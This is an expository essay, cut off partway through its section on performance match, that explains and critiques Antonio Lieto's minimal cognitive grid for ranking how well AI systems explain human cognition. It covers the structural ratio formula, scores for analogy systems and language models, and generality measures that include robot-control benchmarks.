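# Antonio Lieto's minimal cognitive grid for judging whether AI systems explain cognition

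## What the grid is and why Lieto proposed it

The minimal cognitive grid is a method for ranking how well an artificial system can explain the natural system it resembles, usually the human mind. Antonio Lieto, an Italian cognitive scientist now at the University of Salerno, introduced it in *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (2021). The ranking depends on how much of the system copies the mechanisms of the mind, how many kinds of task it covers, and how closely its performance resembles that of people or animals. Lieto first applied the grid in words, and in 2026 he and several colleagues turned it into formulas.

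The grid addresses the old problem that two systems can give the same answers by different means. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both give 56 for seven times eight, but the child recalls a table and the calculator manipulates binary digits, so studying the calculator doesn't show how children do arithmetic. Computational cognitive science, which builds programs to understand the mind, therefore needs more from a program than matching output. In *The Minimal Cognitive Grid*, a short statement of the proposal, Lieto notes that there was already an enormous literature on what makes a program explanatory. He found that it lacked a practical procedure for comparing actual systems.

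### Functional and structural design

Functional design means building a system to produce the right outputs, by whatever mechanism works. Structural design means building it so that its internal mechanisms follow those that scientists attribute to the natural system. The usual illustration, which Donvito and Lieto (2026) repeat in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, is the aeroplane and the bird. Both fly, but an engineer who took an airliner apart would find nothing in it about how a sparrow uses its muscles. (The engineer would learn some aerodynamics that holds for both, an early hint that the distinction is one of degree.)

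The functional approach draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1960 proposal that a mental state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. AI researchers drew a design principle from this idea. In its radical form, as Lieto (2022) describes it in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, the principle was that a program explains a mental faculty if the two have the same functional organisation and the same inputs and outputs. Lieto rejects that claim, arguing that functional systems give no direct account of the mechanisms at work in a person or an animal. He does not object to functional design as engineering, and he allows that functional systems may support other kinds of explanation.

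Lieto and his co-authors use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from a system's human-level output that it works as the human mind does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mistake happens. A person and a machine produce the same output on some task, and an observer uses psychologists' theory of the competence behind the person's output to explain the machine's output too. The matching output doesn't support that explanation, because many different internal organisations can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Da Pelo and colleagues also reject the view that structural likeness alone would make a system cognitive, and they look for both structural likeness and matching output.

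Lieto extends this argument in the slides of a 2024 talk in Turin, *Evitare la trappola comportamentista e la confusione tra sistemi human-like e human-level*. He suggests that once people have ascribed human competence to a machine and it then outperforms humans, they go on to talk of intentionality and existential risk. This seems true of some of that talk, but the risk could still be real. An argument about risk need not rely on the fallacy, because a machine could be dangerous for what it can do, whether or not it does it in a human way. To claim that the machine shows how people think, however, one does have to show that it works in a human way.

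### Building a hypothesis into a machine

Lieto's alternative comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its practitioners built mechanical models of adaptive behaviour, and their procedure is known as the synthetic method.

1. Researchers observe a behaviour B in a natural system S under experimental conditions C.
2. They propose a mechanism M, cognitive or neural, that would produce B.
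3. They build an artificial system A that implements M.
4. They run A under conditions C and compare its behaviour with that of S.

If the two behave alike, the researchers may conclude that M can produce B in those conditions. If the two behave differently, the researchers have reason to drop the hypothesis.

This reasoning resembles the ascription fallacy in moving from similar behaviour to a statement about mechanism. It differs in step 3, where the builders know that A contains M because they put it there, so the comparison tests a hypothesis they had already stated. Success shows only that M is one way to produce the behaviour, and other mechanisms might also produce it.

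An early case is the General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon, John Clifford Shaw and Allen Newell built at the end of the 1950s. Lieto considers it arguably the first cognitively inspired AI system. Its designers took its decision strategies from recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. The program compared its current situation with the goal, searched its memory for an operation that would reduce the difference, applied it and repeated the process. The designers could then compare the program's steps with the human transcripts to find where they differed.

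Newell and Simon's work on number puzzles is an example of what can be learned by comparing a program with people. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver is told that D is 5. The rightmost column then gives T = 0, with 1 to carry. In the second column from the left, O plus E has to end in O, so E is 0 or 9, and since T is already 0, E is 9. R must be odd, because it comes from L + L plus the carried 1, and greater than 5, because the leftmost column adds G to 5. Since 9 is already used, R is 7. Then A has to be 4. Working in this order, the solver can determine each letter without remembering alternatives or backing up from a contradiction. A program with a small short-term memory follows this order for that reason, and people follow roughly the same one. Newell and Simon took the agreement as evidence that people solve problems one step at a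 time with limited short-term memory.

Lieto grants that this program does not model the brain. It resembles the human solver in its assumptions about memory limits and sequential steps, and the rest is functional. Replacing the functional parts with more lifelike ones has no useful end, because a perfect copy would be as hard to understand as the original. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, remarked in 1945 that the best physical model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. In his slides, Lieto makes the related point that even with a complete simulation of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a very simple worm, understanding the organism and testing biological hypotheses remain problematic.

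The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described the same two extremes in 1979. A modeller who places no restrictions on a model gets the functionalism of a Turing machine, an abstract general-purpose computer, while one who applies every possible restriction reproduces a whole human being. Useful models lie between the two, so Lieto treats functional and structural as the ends of a continuum.

A system's place on the continuum does not depend on the technology. Donvito and Lieto put current deep neural networks toward the functional end, despite their brain-derived vocabulary, partly because the brain probably does not learn by backpropagation, the error-correcting procedure that trains them. They put spiking networks, whose units fire in pulses as neurons do, closer to the structural end. Systems that use explicit symbols and rules also vary. Fuzzy and probabilistic logics reproduce some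 of the flexibility of human reasoning, but Donvito and Lieto see no evidence that people reason with them.

### From Webb's seven dimensions to three

The roboticist Barbara Webb looked for criteria before Lieto did. Her 2001 paper *Can Robots Make Good Models of Biological Behaviour?* distinguished seven dimensions along which models of animals differ. The table lists them as Lieto reports them, with what became of each.

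| Webb's dimension | What it covers | Place in Lieto's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Biological relevance | Whether, and how far, the model can generate and test hypotheses about a given biological system | Part of the functional/structural ratio |
| Level | Which basic elements the model leaves without internal structure | No dimension of its own |
| Generality | How many different biological systems the model can represent | Generality, now a matter of tasks and faculties |
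| Abstraction | How much detail of the natural system the model includes | No dimension of its own |
| Structural accuracy | How similar the model's mechanisms are to those of the target | Part of the functional/structural ratio |
| Performance match | How similar the model's results are to those of the target | Performance match, with errors and execution times added |
| Medium | The physical material of the model | No dimension of its own |

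In the 2022 article, Lieto first objects that Webb's scope is too narrow. She wrote about robots and deliberately excluded models that exist only inside a computer, which rules out most cognitive modelling. Her constraints are biological and exclude psychological ones, such as the rules of thumb people use when they decide under uncertainty. She uses "medium" to mean essentially whether the model has a robot body, which leaves out brain-like chips and devices that join living tissue to electronics. Lieto also finds that biological relevance and structural accuracy largely overlap, and that Webb gives no clear method for determining either. He thinks her list is useful as an atlas of designs but too intuitive to classify systems precisely.

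Lieto's complaint about scope is the less damaging one, since Webb chose her subject and he accepts that many of her criteria would also apply to simulations. The lack of a method matters more, and his own grid should be judged by whether it provides one.

His three dimensions are these.

To find the **functional/structural ratio**, the assessor classifies each of the system's components, including its heuristics, as functional or structural. A lower ratio of functional to structural components is better. The classification also shows where an explanation could apply, since a direct mechanistic explanation would normally make sense only for the structural components.

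**Generality** is the extent to which one system can simulate a range of biological or cognitive functions. An assessor might measure it by counting the faculties the system models. Lieto attributes this dimension to Webb, though Webb was counting the natural systems a model could represent.

To judge **performance match**, the assessor compares the system's results with those of the natural system, preferably on a battery of validated psychological tests. Beyond accuracy, the system should make similar errors and take a similar amount of time to complete its tasks.

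Lieto wants assessors to take the three dimensions together, because a system could match human accuracy, errors and timing and still have nothing structural in it. He also deliberately leaves out Webb's "level". In the 2021 book he holds that the level of abstraction is irrelevant to a model's plausibility, since a model of symbols and a model of neurons can both be faithful to what they represent. Bianchini (2023), who reviewed the book for the philosophy journal *Argumenta*, calls this position somewhat controversial, because researchers have long argued over which level is the right one, but he credits Lieto with trying to get past that dispute.

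### Graded and non-subjective

The book defines the grid as a "non subjective, graded" framework that allows both quantitative and qualitative analysis. "Graded" means that the grid ranks systems instead of giving each one a yes or a no. "Non subjective" is meant to distinguish the grid from two older tests.

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends on the judge's impression, and only the output counts. A review of Lieto's book in *ACM Computing Reviews* adds that the grid depends less on language than the Turing test does.

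The Newell test grades theories against twelve criteria. Allen Newell, who helped build the General Problem Solver, had listed conditions that a complete theory of the mind ought to meet. In 2003 the psychologists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere turned his list into the twelve criteria, which include flexible behaviour, operation in real time, learning, natural language and a plausible realisation in the brain. They graded two theories, including ACT-R, which Anderson had developed himself. Since the Newell test already gives grades, the grid's advantage over it has to be greater objectivity.

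This may not have been much of an advantage in the grid's first form. The questions concern a system's design and measurable behaviour, which is an improvement on a judge's hunch. But somebody still has to decide which components count as structural, and the 2022 article has no rule for that decision or for weighing one dimension against another. Lieto writes there that quantitative ratings are possible "in principle".

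In the same article, Lieto applies the grid to an experiment published in 2000. Zelenin and colleagues used an electromechanical device to replace a part of the nervous system that helps a lamprey, an eel-like fish, stay upright. The device picked up signals from the fish's neurons and produced corrective movements, and the fish kept its balance about as well as an intact one. Lieto judges the device entirely functional, so the ratio "cannot be used". Its generality is limited to the part it replaces. Its performance matches well, but the experimenters reported nothing about failures, so errors cannot be compared. He concludes that the device has no direct power to explain the tissue it replaces, though biologists may still learn something from the experiment as a whole.

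### Watson, AlphaGo and the cognitive architectures

In chapter 4 of the book, Lieto applies the grid to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He classifies Watson as symbolic and AlphaGo as connectionist, meaning that it uses neural networks.

Lieto judges both programs purely functional on the functional/structural ratio, and says neither helps explain how people solve the same problems. Da Pelo and colleagues specify that such systems don't explain how people organise and retrieve what they know when they answer a question, or how they plan and decide. Applying Lieto's definitions directly suggests that the programs do little better on the other two dimensions. Their generality is low because each was famous for a single activity. The remaining dimension rewards resemblance to human performance,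 so their superhuman results count against them.

Bringsjord, Bello and Oswald (2024), in *The Minimal Cognitive Grid+, Universal Cognition and Perceptual Performance*, sum up the chapter's findings as "acute deficiencies" in both systems, with cognition "nowhere to be seen". The grid does not support that last claim, because a poor ranking means that Watson does not explain human question answering, but doesn't show whether Watson has some nonhuman kind of cognition. Lieto leaves that possibility open in his slides, where he recommends functional AI as a way to explore "possible minds".

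The chapter also covers three systems intended to model human psychology. SOAR and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, programs that implement a general theory of how the mind's parts fit together and that researchers use to build models of particular tasks. According to Bianchini, Lieto criticizes both for holding too little knowledge and only one type of it. People, by contrast, categorize things in several ways. For example, a whale looks like a typical fish, but most adults know that it is a mammal.

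The third system, DUAL PECCS, is Lieto's own attempt to fix the second fault. It stores concepts both as strict definitions and as typical features or remembered examples, and it lets quick judgements of typicality interact with rule-based deduction. Lieto is therefore using his own method to assess a system he helped design, and Bianchini's account of the chapter includes criticisms of SOAR and ACT-R but no ratings that would let a reader compare the three systems. The account also says that psychologists whose experiments inspired DUAL PECCS can get new ideas from its performance, which Lieto considers exactly the type of result a computational science of the mind should seek.

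## The functional/structural ratio: how much of a system follows a theory of the mind

An assessor can work out a functional/structural ratio only if a system has structural parts to count. In *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, Lieto considers two devices that have none. One is the electromechanical device that kept the lamprey upright, and the other is from an experiment, published by Carmena and colleagues in 2003, in which monkeys' brain signals moved a cursor on a screen.

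### Devices connected to living tissue

Carmena's team implanted electrodes in frontal and parietal areas of two monkeys' brains. The monkeys learned to move a cursor to a target with a hand-held pole, to change the cursor's size by gripping the pole, and to do both together. Meanwhile, the team trained a linear model to predict hand position, hand velocity and grip force from the brain activity. In the second phase, the model's output controlled the cursor and the pole had no effect.

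The linear model, like the lamprey device, has no structural parts, meaning parts intended to work as the tissue does. The ratio of functional to structural parts is therefore undefined for both, and Lieto enters "not applicable."

The whole hybrid, animal plus device, does have a ratio, because Lieto counts the living tissue as structural. The ratio therefore improves as the experimenters replace less of the animal, and an untouched lamprey would score best. Rosenblueth and Wiener made a similar point when they wrote that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one.

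Lieto argues that each hybrid can still explain something indirectly. Zelenin's team built the device to follow an existing hypothesis about how activity in the lamprey's nerve pathway relates to the fish's roll angle. Since the fish kept its balance, the team concluded that the hypothesis also holds for the natural pathway. This is a functional account of the missing part because it specifies what the pathway does but not how its neurons do it.

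The monkey experiment provided information about the tissue connected to the device. Many neurons in these areas fire most when the arm moves in a particular direction. This directional tuning weakened as soon as the model took over the cursor, even while the monkeys were still moving the pole, so the tuning could not simply reflect the felt position of the arm. It weakened further when the monkeys stopped moving their limbs, then partly recovered as they got better at controlling the cursor by brain activity alone. Carmena's team proposed that the monkeys' brains had gradually built a representation of the new device from what the animals saw.

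Lieto rates the lamprey hybrid higher in explanatory potential than the monkey study because its makers compared it with an intact fish, while the monkey researchers made no such comparison. But it was the monkey study that led to tentative hypotheses about brain mechanisms. So a hybrid's place on the grid seems a poor guide to how much researchers can learn from experimenting with it.

The philosopher Carl Craver reached a similar view of prostheses in 2010. A robotic arm may do everything its owner needs without matching the input-output behaviour of a biological arm, and matching that behaviour would still not give it the same mechanism. Lieto agrees, but he thinks Craver's account misses the difference between the two kinds of experiment.

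### The 2026 formula

Donvito and Lieto replaced the count of parts with a checklist. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Choose one or more psychological theories of the ability in question.
2. Derive from them a list of constraints, which are mechanisms that the theories attribute to the mind.
3. Give the system a score *s* for each constraint: 1 if it implements the mechanism, 0 if it does not.
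4. Give each constraint a weight *w* for its importance, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Multiply each score by its weight and add the results to get the structural score S.

The functional score is whatever remains, 1 − S. The ratio is then

ratio = (1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A purely functional system, which had no defined ratio in 2022, now gets 1/0.01 = 100. That value depends only on the constant, so 0.001 would have given 1,000. Donvito and Lieto treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of high structural plausibility. This requires S to be above 0.495.

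Because a low ratio is good and the grid's other scores run from 0 to 1 with high values good, Donvito and Lieto invert the ratio and rescale it. If I is the inverse, the normalised score is I / (1 + I). Substituting the formula gives

I = (S + 0.01) / (1 − S)

1 + I = (1 − S + S + 0.01) / (1 − S) = 1.01 / (1 − S)

I / (1 + I) = (S + 0.01) / 1.01

The term 1 − S cancels, leaving S with a small offset, so the ratio adds no information beyond S. Donvito and Lieto acknowledge this but keep the ratio because it makes the differences between systems easier to see. The lowest and highest structural scores in their comparison differ by a factor of 6, while the corresponding ratios differ by a factor of about 12.

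### Four systems and six constraints

Donvito and Lieto applied the formula to systems that handle analogies and metaphors. They took their constraints from two theories.

Structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, holds that people understand an analogy by matching relations. Electrons in a circuit are nothing like passengers in a subway tunnel, but a resistor slows the current as a narrow barrier slows the crowd. Donvito and Lieto derive four constraints from the theory:

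- **One-to-one mapping:** each element on one side matches at most one element on the other.
- **Parallel connectivity:** if two relations match, the things they relate must match in the same order.
- **Systematicity:** a connected system of relations is a better match than isolated similarities.
- **Inferential projection:** the match yields new conclusions about the less familiar side.

In the categorisation theory of metaphor, by contrast, someone who hears "my lawyer is a shark" forms a temporary category, roughly vicious and aggressive beings, and puts the lawyer in it. The **categorisation** constraint requires a system to form such a category and place the subject in it. The **property selection** constraint requires the system to carry over only the relevant properties, such as the shark's aggression but not its fins.

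The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program from the 1980s, implements Gentner's theory directly. Its users describe two situations in logical notation. SME finds possible matches between their elements, discards those that break one-to-one mapping or parallel connectivity, and combines the rest into overall mappings. It then scores each mapping, giving more credit for connected relations. When SME compared the solar system with the atom, the mapping of sun to nucleus and planet to electron scored 6.03, while one that paired the sun's mass with the electron's scored 1.87.

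SME can also infer facts about the second situation that nobody entered. In one test, the first situation was water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker was higher. The second was a bar joining hot coffee to an ice cube. SME matched pressure with temperature and inferred that the temperature difference makes heat flow along the bar.

CogSketch turns a user's sketch into a description of objects and spatial relations and uses SME for the matching, so it gets the same structural score as SME.

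MET-CL, which Lieto built with Gian Luca Pozzato and Stefano Zoia, follows the categorisation theory. It treats one concept as the head and the other as a modifier, and adds to the head any typical properties of the modifier that are compatible with it.

The fourth entry is large language models as a group, mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Nobody designed them around either theory.

| Constraint | Theory | Weight | SME and CogSketch | MET-CL | Language models |
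|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | Structure-mapping | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parallel connectivity | Structure-mapping | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Systematicity | Structure-mapping | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferential projection | Structure-mapping | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Categorisation | Categorisation | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Property selection | Categorisation | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Structural score S** | | | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.1** |
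| **Ratio** | | | **0.66** | **1.46** | **8.18** |
| **Normalised score** | | | **0.604** | **0.406** | **0.109** |

(Donvito and Lieto print 0.65 for the first ratio, and 0.606 and 0.407 for the first two normalised scores, because they worked from rounded figures.)

### How firm the ranking is

Donvito and Lieto tested the ranking by raising and lowering each weight by 30%, one at a time, and rescaling the others to keep the total at 1. The order of the systems never changed, although some ratios changed considerably. The language models' ratio changed by up to 42% when the weight of inferential projection changed, because that is the only constraint they satisfy.

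The test varied the weights but not the scores, one of which looks doubtful. Donvito and Lieto write that MET-CL satisfies inferential projection because it produces properties that were not in the original description and that human judges found informative. Yet in their table they score it 0 on this criterion. A score of 1 would raise MET-CL's S to 0.5 and lower its ratio from 1.46 to about 0.98, just below the dividing line of 1.

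It would also undo the robustness result. With the corrected score, raising the weight of categorisation by 30% gives MET-CL a structural score of 0.564 and SME 0.523, which reverses their ranking. Lowering the weight of systematicity by 30% also reverses it, with MET-CL at 0.564 and SME at 0.549. Even with the published scores the margin is small, since a 39% increase in the weight of categorisation produces a tie.

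There is a case for the 0, however. In structure-mapping theory, inferential projection means drawing conclusions from a mapping, and MET-CL makes no mapping. But then the language models should also get 0. Donvito and Lieto write that these models do not implement inferential projection as the theory defines it, and give them credit because they behave as if they did. On the strict definition MET-CL gets 0.4 and the language models 0. On the loose one they get 0.5 and 0.1. The published table combines the strict score for MET-CL with the loose score for the language models, and no single reading of the constraint produces it. (The inconsistency works against Lieto's own system, so it can hardly be favouritism.)

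The credit given to language models is a problem for the method as well as for the total score. Under the scoring rule, a system that produces an effect through a mechanism other than the one in the theory satisfies the constraint only functionally and should get a structural score of 0. Inferring the mechanism from the output is the ascription fallacy, which the grid is supposed to prevent.

### Choosing the theories and the weights

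SME satisfies every constraint from structure-mapping theory and neither of the other two. MET-CL, as published, satisfies only those two. Their scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are therefore the shares of the total weight that Donvito and Lieto gave to the two theories. If each theory had received half the weight, SME and MET-CL would have tied, and with the corrected score for inferential projection, MET-CL would have scored higher.

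Donvito and Lieto give systematicity and categorisation the largest weights because each is the central claim of its theory. This is reasonable, but it does not determine how much total weight each theory should have. They concede that they did not derive the weights automatically from data, and they leave doing so as an open problem. The choice of theories matters too. They mention Amos Tversky's 1977 account of similarity as a rival to structure-mapping but take no constraints from it.

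They test every system against both theories because each has evidence behind it, and it would be unfair to judge MET-CL only by a theory it was never meant to follow. But this means a system must implement two competing accounts to get a perfect score. If people understand metaphors entirely by categorisation, MET-CL has the right mechanism but still scores 0.4, below SME. Separate scores for each theory would avoid this and let readers apply their own view of which theory is right.

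Da Pelo and colleagues, who reuse the formula, call the grid a "non-subjective" method. That is true of the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat and check for errors, but choosing the theories and weights still takes expert judgement. The 2026 version makes those judgements explicit, which is an improvement on the verbal ratings of 2021 and 2022.

### Scoring a network that nobody designed in parts

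An assessor can read SME's program and find the step that enforces one-to-one mapping. A language model has no such step to find, because its makers specify an architecture and a training procedure, and training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does.

Donvito and Lieto rely mostly on how the models behave. GPT-4 and related models often chose wrong answers in a set of more than 400 scientific analogies with misleading alternatives. Other researchers found that rewording a prompt or adding distractions changed the models' answers. A third group found that models matched the accuracy of children aged 7 to 12 on simple verbal analogies, but largely by picking associated words. Donvito and Lieto infer from these results that the models lack one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity.

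The results are evidence about mechanism, but failure is uncertain evidence, just as success is. A person who falls for a distractor may have the right mechanism and have made a mistake. The models tested are also old, and Donvito and Lieto note that nobody had systematically assessed later ones, such as GPT-5.2, on these tasks. If a newer model with much the same architecture stopped making these errors, the case for scoring it 0 would weaken, even though the score is supposed to measure structure.

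The evidence for the other constraints is thinner. Donvito and Lieto describe systematicity in language models as open to debate. One study found that GPT-3 was sensitive to deeper relations in stories, but two later papers criticised that study's methods. Donvito and Lieto also consider it unresolved whether the models form categories or select properties as the categorisation theory requires. All three constraints get 0, and together they carry 0.7 of the weight. The published structural score for language models is 0.1, but it could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how the open questions are resolved and how one reads inferential projection.

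Yes-or-no scoring hides this, because a 0 can mean either that the mechanism is absent or that nobody knows. It also cannot represent a mechanism that operates only some of the time. For example, a network might prefer connected relations in short stories but use word association in long ones. Donvito and Lieto defend the binary scale because they are asking whether a mechanism is present at all, which is often a fair question for a hand-built program. For a trained network, a range of possible scores would be more accurate.

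Better evidence would have to come from inside the models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained network performs. To credit a language model with systematicity, for example, they would want to find internal components that represent relations, disable them, and check that the model loses its preference for connected relations but can still make simple word associations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that future research draw explicit parallels between the mechanisms found in networks and established accounts of human attention, memory, language and executive control.

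With such findings, users of the grid would also have to decide what the ratio measures. In 2022 Lieto described the grid as a tool for detecting a system's explicit design assumptions. The 2026 rule is based on whether a system implements a mechanism, whatever its designers intended. SME gets the same score under both descriptions, but a language model that had acquired one-to-one mapping in training would get 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The second seems better, because an explanation depends on what the system does inside, not on how it came to do it.

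### Why structure should come first

Donvito and Lieto defend giving priority to structure with an argument from Craver and another philosopher, David Kaplan. Both are "new mechanists", who hold that explaining a phenomenon means identifying the mechanism that produces it. On this view, a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements correspond to elements of that mechanism, even if its predictions are good.

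Donvito and Lieto conclude that breadth and a close fit to behaviour should not make up for missing mechanisms, and they give structure half the weight in their overall plausibility score. But in a weighted sum, strong results elsewhere always make up for missing mechanisms to some extent, so their conclusion requires a minimum structural score.

Other philosophers deny that all explanation in this area has to be mechanistic. Kaplan proposed his mapping requirement to replace the idea that computational analysis stands apart from mechanism, but Chirimuuta, in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends computational explanation as a distinct kind. Frances Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), describes a common type of explanation that starts from a mathematical function. For example, a researcher might propose that an early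 stage of vision computes a certain filter over light intensities, then explain how computing it in ordinary surroundings amounts to detecting edges. If that counts as an explanation, a system with a structural score near 0 could still help explain a mental ability by showing which function the mind computes. The ratio ranks only mechanistic explanatory power, and Lieto allows for other kinds of explanation, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the thing being ranked.

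Kaplan and Craver's mechanist argument also requires a model to correspond to the actual mechanism, whereas S measures how well it corresponds to a theory of that mechanism. If structure-mapping theory is wrong, SME faithfully models an incorrect theory. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses a related distinction of Craver's, between models that only describe and predict a phenomenon and models that explain it. The paper separates the question of how a system could produce a behaviour from the question of how it actually does. A high structural score bears mainly on the first question. For evidence on the second, the paper cites a type of image-recognition network whose mechanisms appear to correspond to those of the brain's ventral visual pathway. Such networks learn from data, so learning does not rule out structural likeness.

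Donvito and Lieto cite a 2026 chapter by the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski as a sign that neuroscience is adopting the grid, but they do not say how he uses it. One philosophical chapter is slim evidence that a whole science is adopting a method. The chapter, about the relationship between functional and mechanistic approaches to neuroscience, appears in *Neurocognitive Foundations of Mind*, a collection edited by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. In *Rethinking the Mind with Neuroscience*, Piccinini argues that theories of the mind risk losing touch with reality if they ignore the brain. All six constraints in the analogy study come from theories in psychology and linguistics, so by his standard they need support from neuroscience too.

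Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization*, argues that anyone who models a system as complex as the brain has to simplify, for instance by merging several causes into one variable. He ends with a checklist for validating models, an approach similar to Lieto's. But if simplification is necessary, a 0 on some constraint may mean the modeller sensibly left out a mechanism that did not matter for the question, and the structural score counts this the same as a mechanism the modeller got wrong.

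## Generality, performance match and the overall score

The structural score makes up half of the overall plausibility score that Donvito and Lieto introduced in 2026. Generality and performance match make up the other half, and neither depends on mechanism.

### Five domains of ability

To measure generality, Donvito and Lieto start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from patterns in test scores. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below that, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Donvito and Lieto reduce it to five domains: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning (which includes analogy), visual processing, language, and sensory and motor ability. A system gets 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering part of it and 0 otherwise. The formula is

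G = 0.5 × (average of the first four scores) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score)

| System | Quantitative | Fluid reasoning | Visual | Language | Sensory and motor | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| SME | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| MET-CL | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Language models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Sensory and motor ability gets half the weight because, according to research on embodied cognition, higher thought is rooted in perception and action. Donvito and Lieto also publish an alternative that weights all five domains equally. All four systems score 0 for sensory and motor ability, so the choice only rescales generality, which is 0.5 times the cognitive average with the first weights and 0.8 times with equal weights. The rescaling changes how much generality adds to the overall score, and one of the published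 rankings depends on it.

Donvito and Lieto left the theory's memory and speed abilities off the list because they expected performance match to capture them. In practice it doesn't, because they entered no response times and none of their tests measures memory directly.

Donvito and Lieto give language models the full mark of 1 for fluid reasoning, which is generous given the evidence they cite. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 solved fewer than 4 of 40 tasks, while the median person solved 15. Donvito and Lieto conclude that language models fall short of abstract reasoning but still give them the full mark, largely because GPT-3 did well on analogies. SME gets only 0.5 because it covers little besides analogy.

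Newer models have earned the mark. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the same series, is a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns.

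The language-model row also combines different systems, although Lieto defined generality as the range of a single system. The credit for vision comes from models that accept images, such as GPT-4V, while some of the performance scores come from text-only models such as GPT-3. Scored alone, with no credit for vision, GPT-3 would get at most 0.375.

### Language models that control robots

Donvito and Lieto scored language models 0 for sensory and motor ability because the models they studied had no senses or body. By late 2026 several groups had connected newer models to robots.

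In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid with a head camera and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding on an abacus, but no model finished with even one item of laundry in the washing machine.

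Physical robots are harder. According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which evaluates robot software, the best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, taking about 30 minutes per task.

The language model's share of this skill depends on the setup. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, found that models from before GPT-6 mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. When the models commanded a robot arm directly, the best one completed 5.5% of its tasks. Models did much better when they supervised a separate, pretrained controller that handled the movements. In that case, an assessor would have to decide whether the system under test is the language model alone or the model and controller together, much as Lieto had to separate the lamprey device from the fish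 it was attached to. This is less of a problem for GPT-6 Astra. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra specifies the gripper's positions itself, though it pauses for seconds between movements.

A score of 0.5 on the three-point scale seems about right for the best current models. They can guide movement by sight, but unreliably, and the domain also includes touch and smell. That score would raise their generality from 0.5 to 0.75.

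### MCG+ and the links between faculties

Adding up domains does not measure whether a system's abilities work together. In MCG+, their extension of the grid, Bringsjord and colleagues therefore represent each cognitive faculty as a point in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points. A one-way link means that data flow from one faculty to another, and a two-way link means that the two can operate together. They calculate generality from quantities such as the number of points and links. A robot that uses what it sees to plan would therefore score higher than one with the same faculties whose vision never informs its planning.

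This is a better idea of generality than a checklist, but it is harder to apply because, in a trained network, an assessor would first have to find the faculties and trace the data between them. Bringsjord and colleagues say that MCG+ agrees with Lieto's verdicts on Watson and AlphaGo, but their 2024 abstract gives no figures.

MCG+ also measures something different from Lieto's grid. It gives an agent a single score for "cognitive power", and in the simplified version the performance part is a sum of test scores. A superhuman result raises that sum but lowers performance match in the 2026 formulas.

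Bringsjord and colleagues contrast cognitive power with universal intelligence, a measure that Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg developed in the 2000s. It adds up the reward an agent can obtain in every environment, giving each environment a weight:

Υ(agent) = Σ weight × reward(agent, environment)

An agent could be maximally intelligent by this measure and have almost no cognitive power under MCG+. One would expect this divergence, because the first measure counts only results, while MCG+ also counts how the agent is organised. Bringsjord and colleagues, however, think it needs investigating.

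Their second claim is that the most celebrated AI agents lack human-level perception. They propose a test in which an agent studies a picture of assorted objects for a minute, then answers questions from memory, such as whether a zebra was to the right of a bird. They state in a footnote that OpenAI's GPT models cannot answer such questions, but they don't name a model or give scores. The abstract dates from May 2024, and the claim that leading agents cannot attend to objects and use what they see is now outdated, because models have since steered robots by camera. Whether those models perceive as people do is a separate question, which belongs to the structural dimension.

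### How performance match works

Performance match has three parts, each between 0 and 1.

1. **Accuracy (A).** Subtract the human score from the system's score on each test, average the differences, and drop the sign to get D. Then A = 1/(1 + D).
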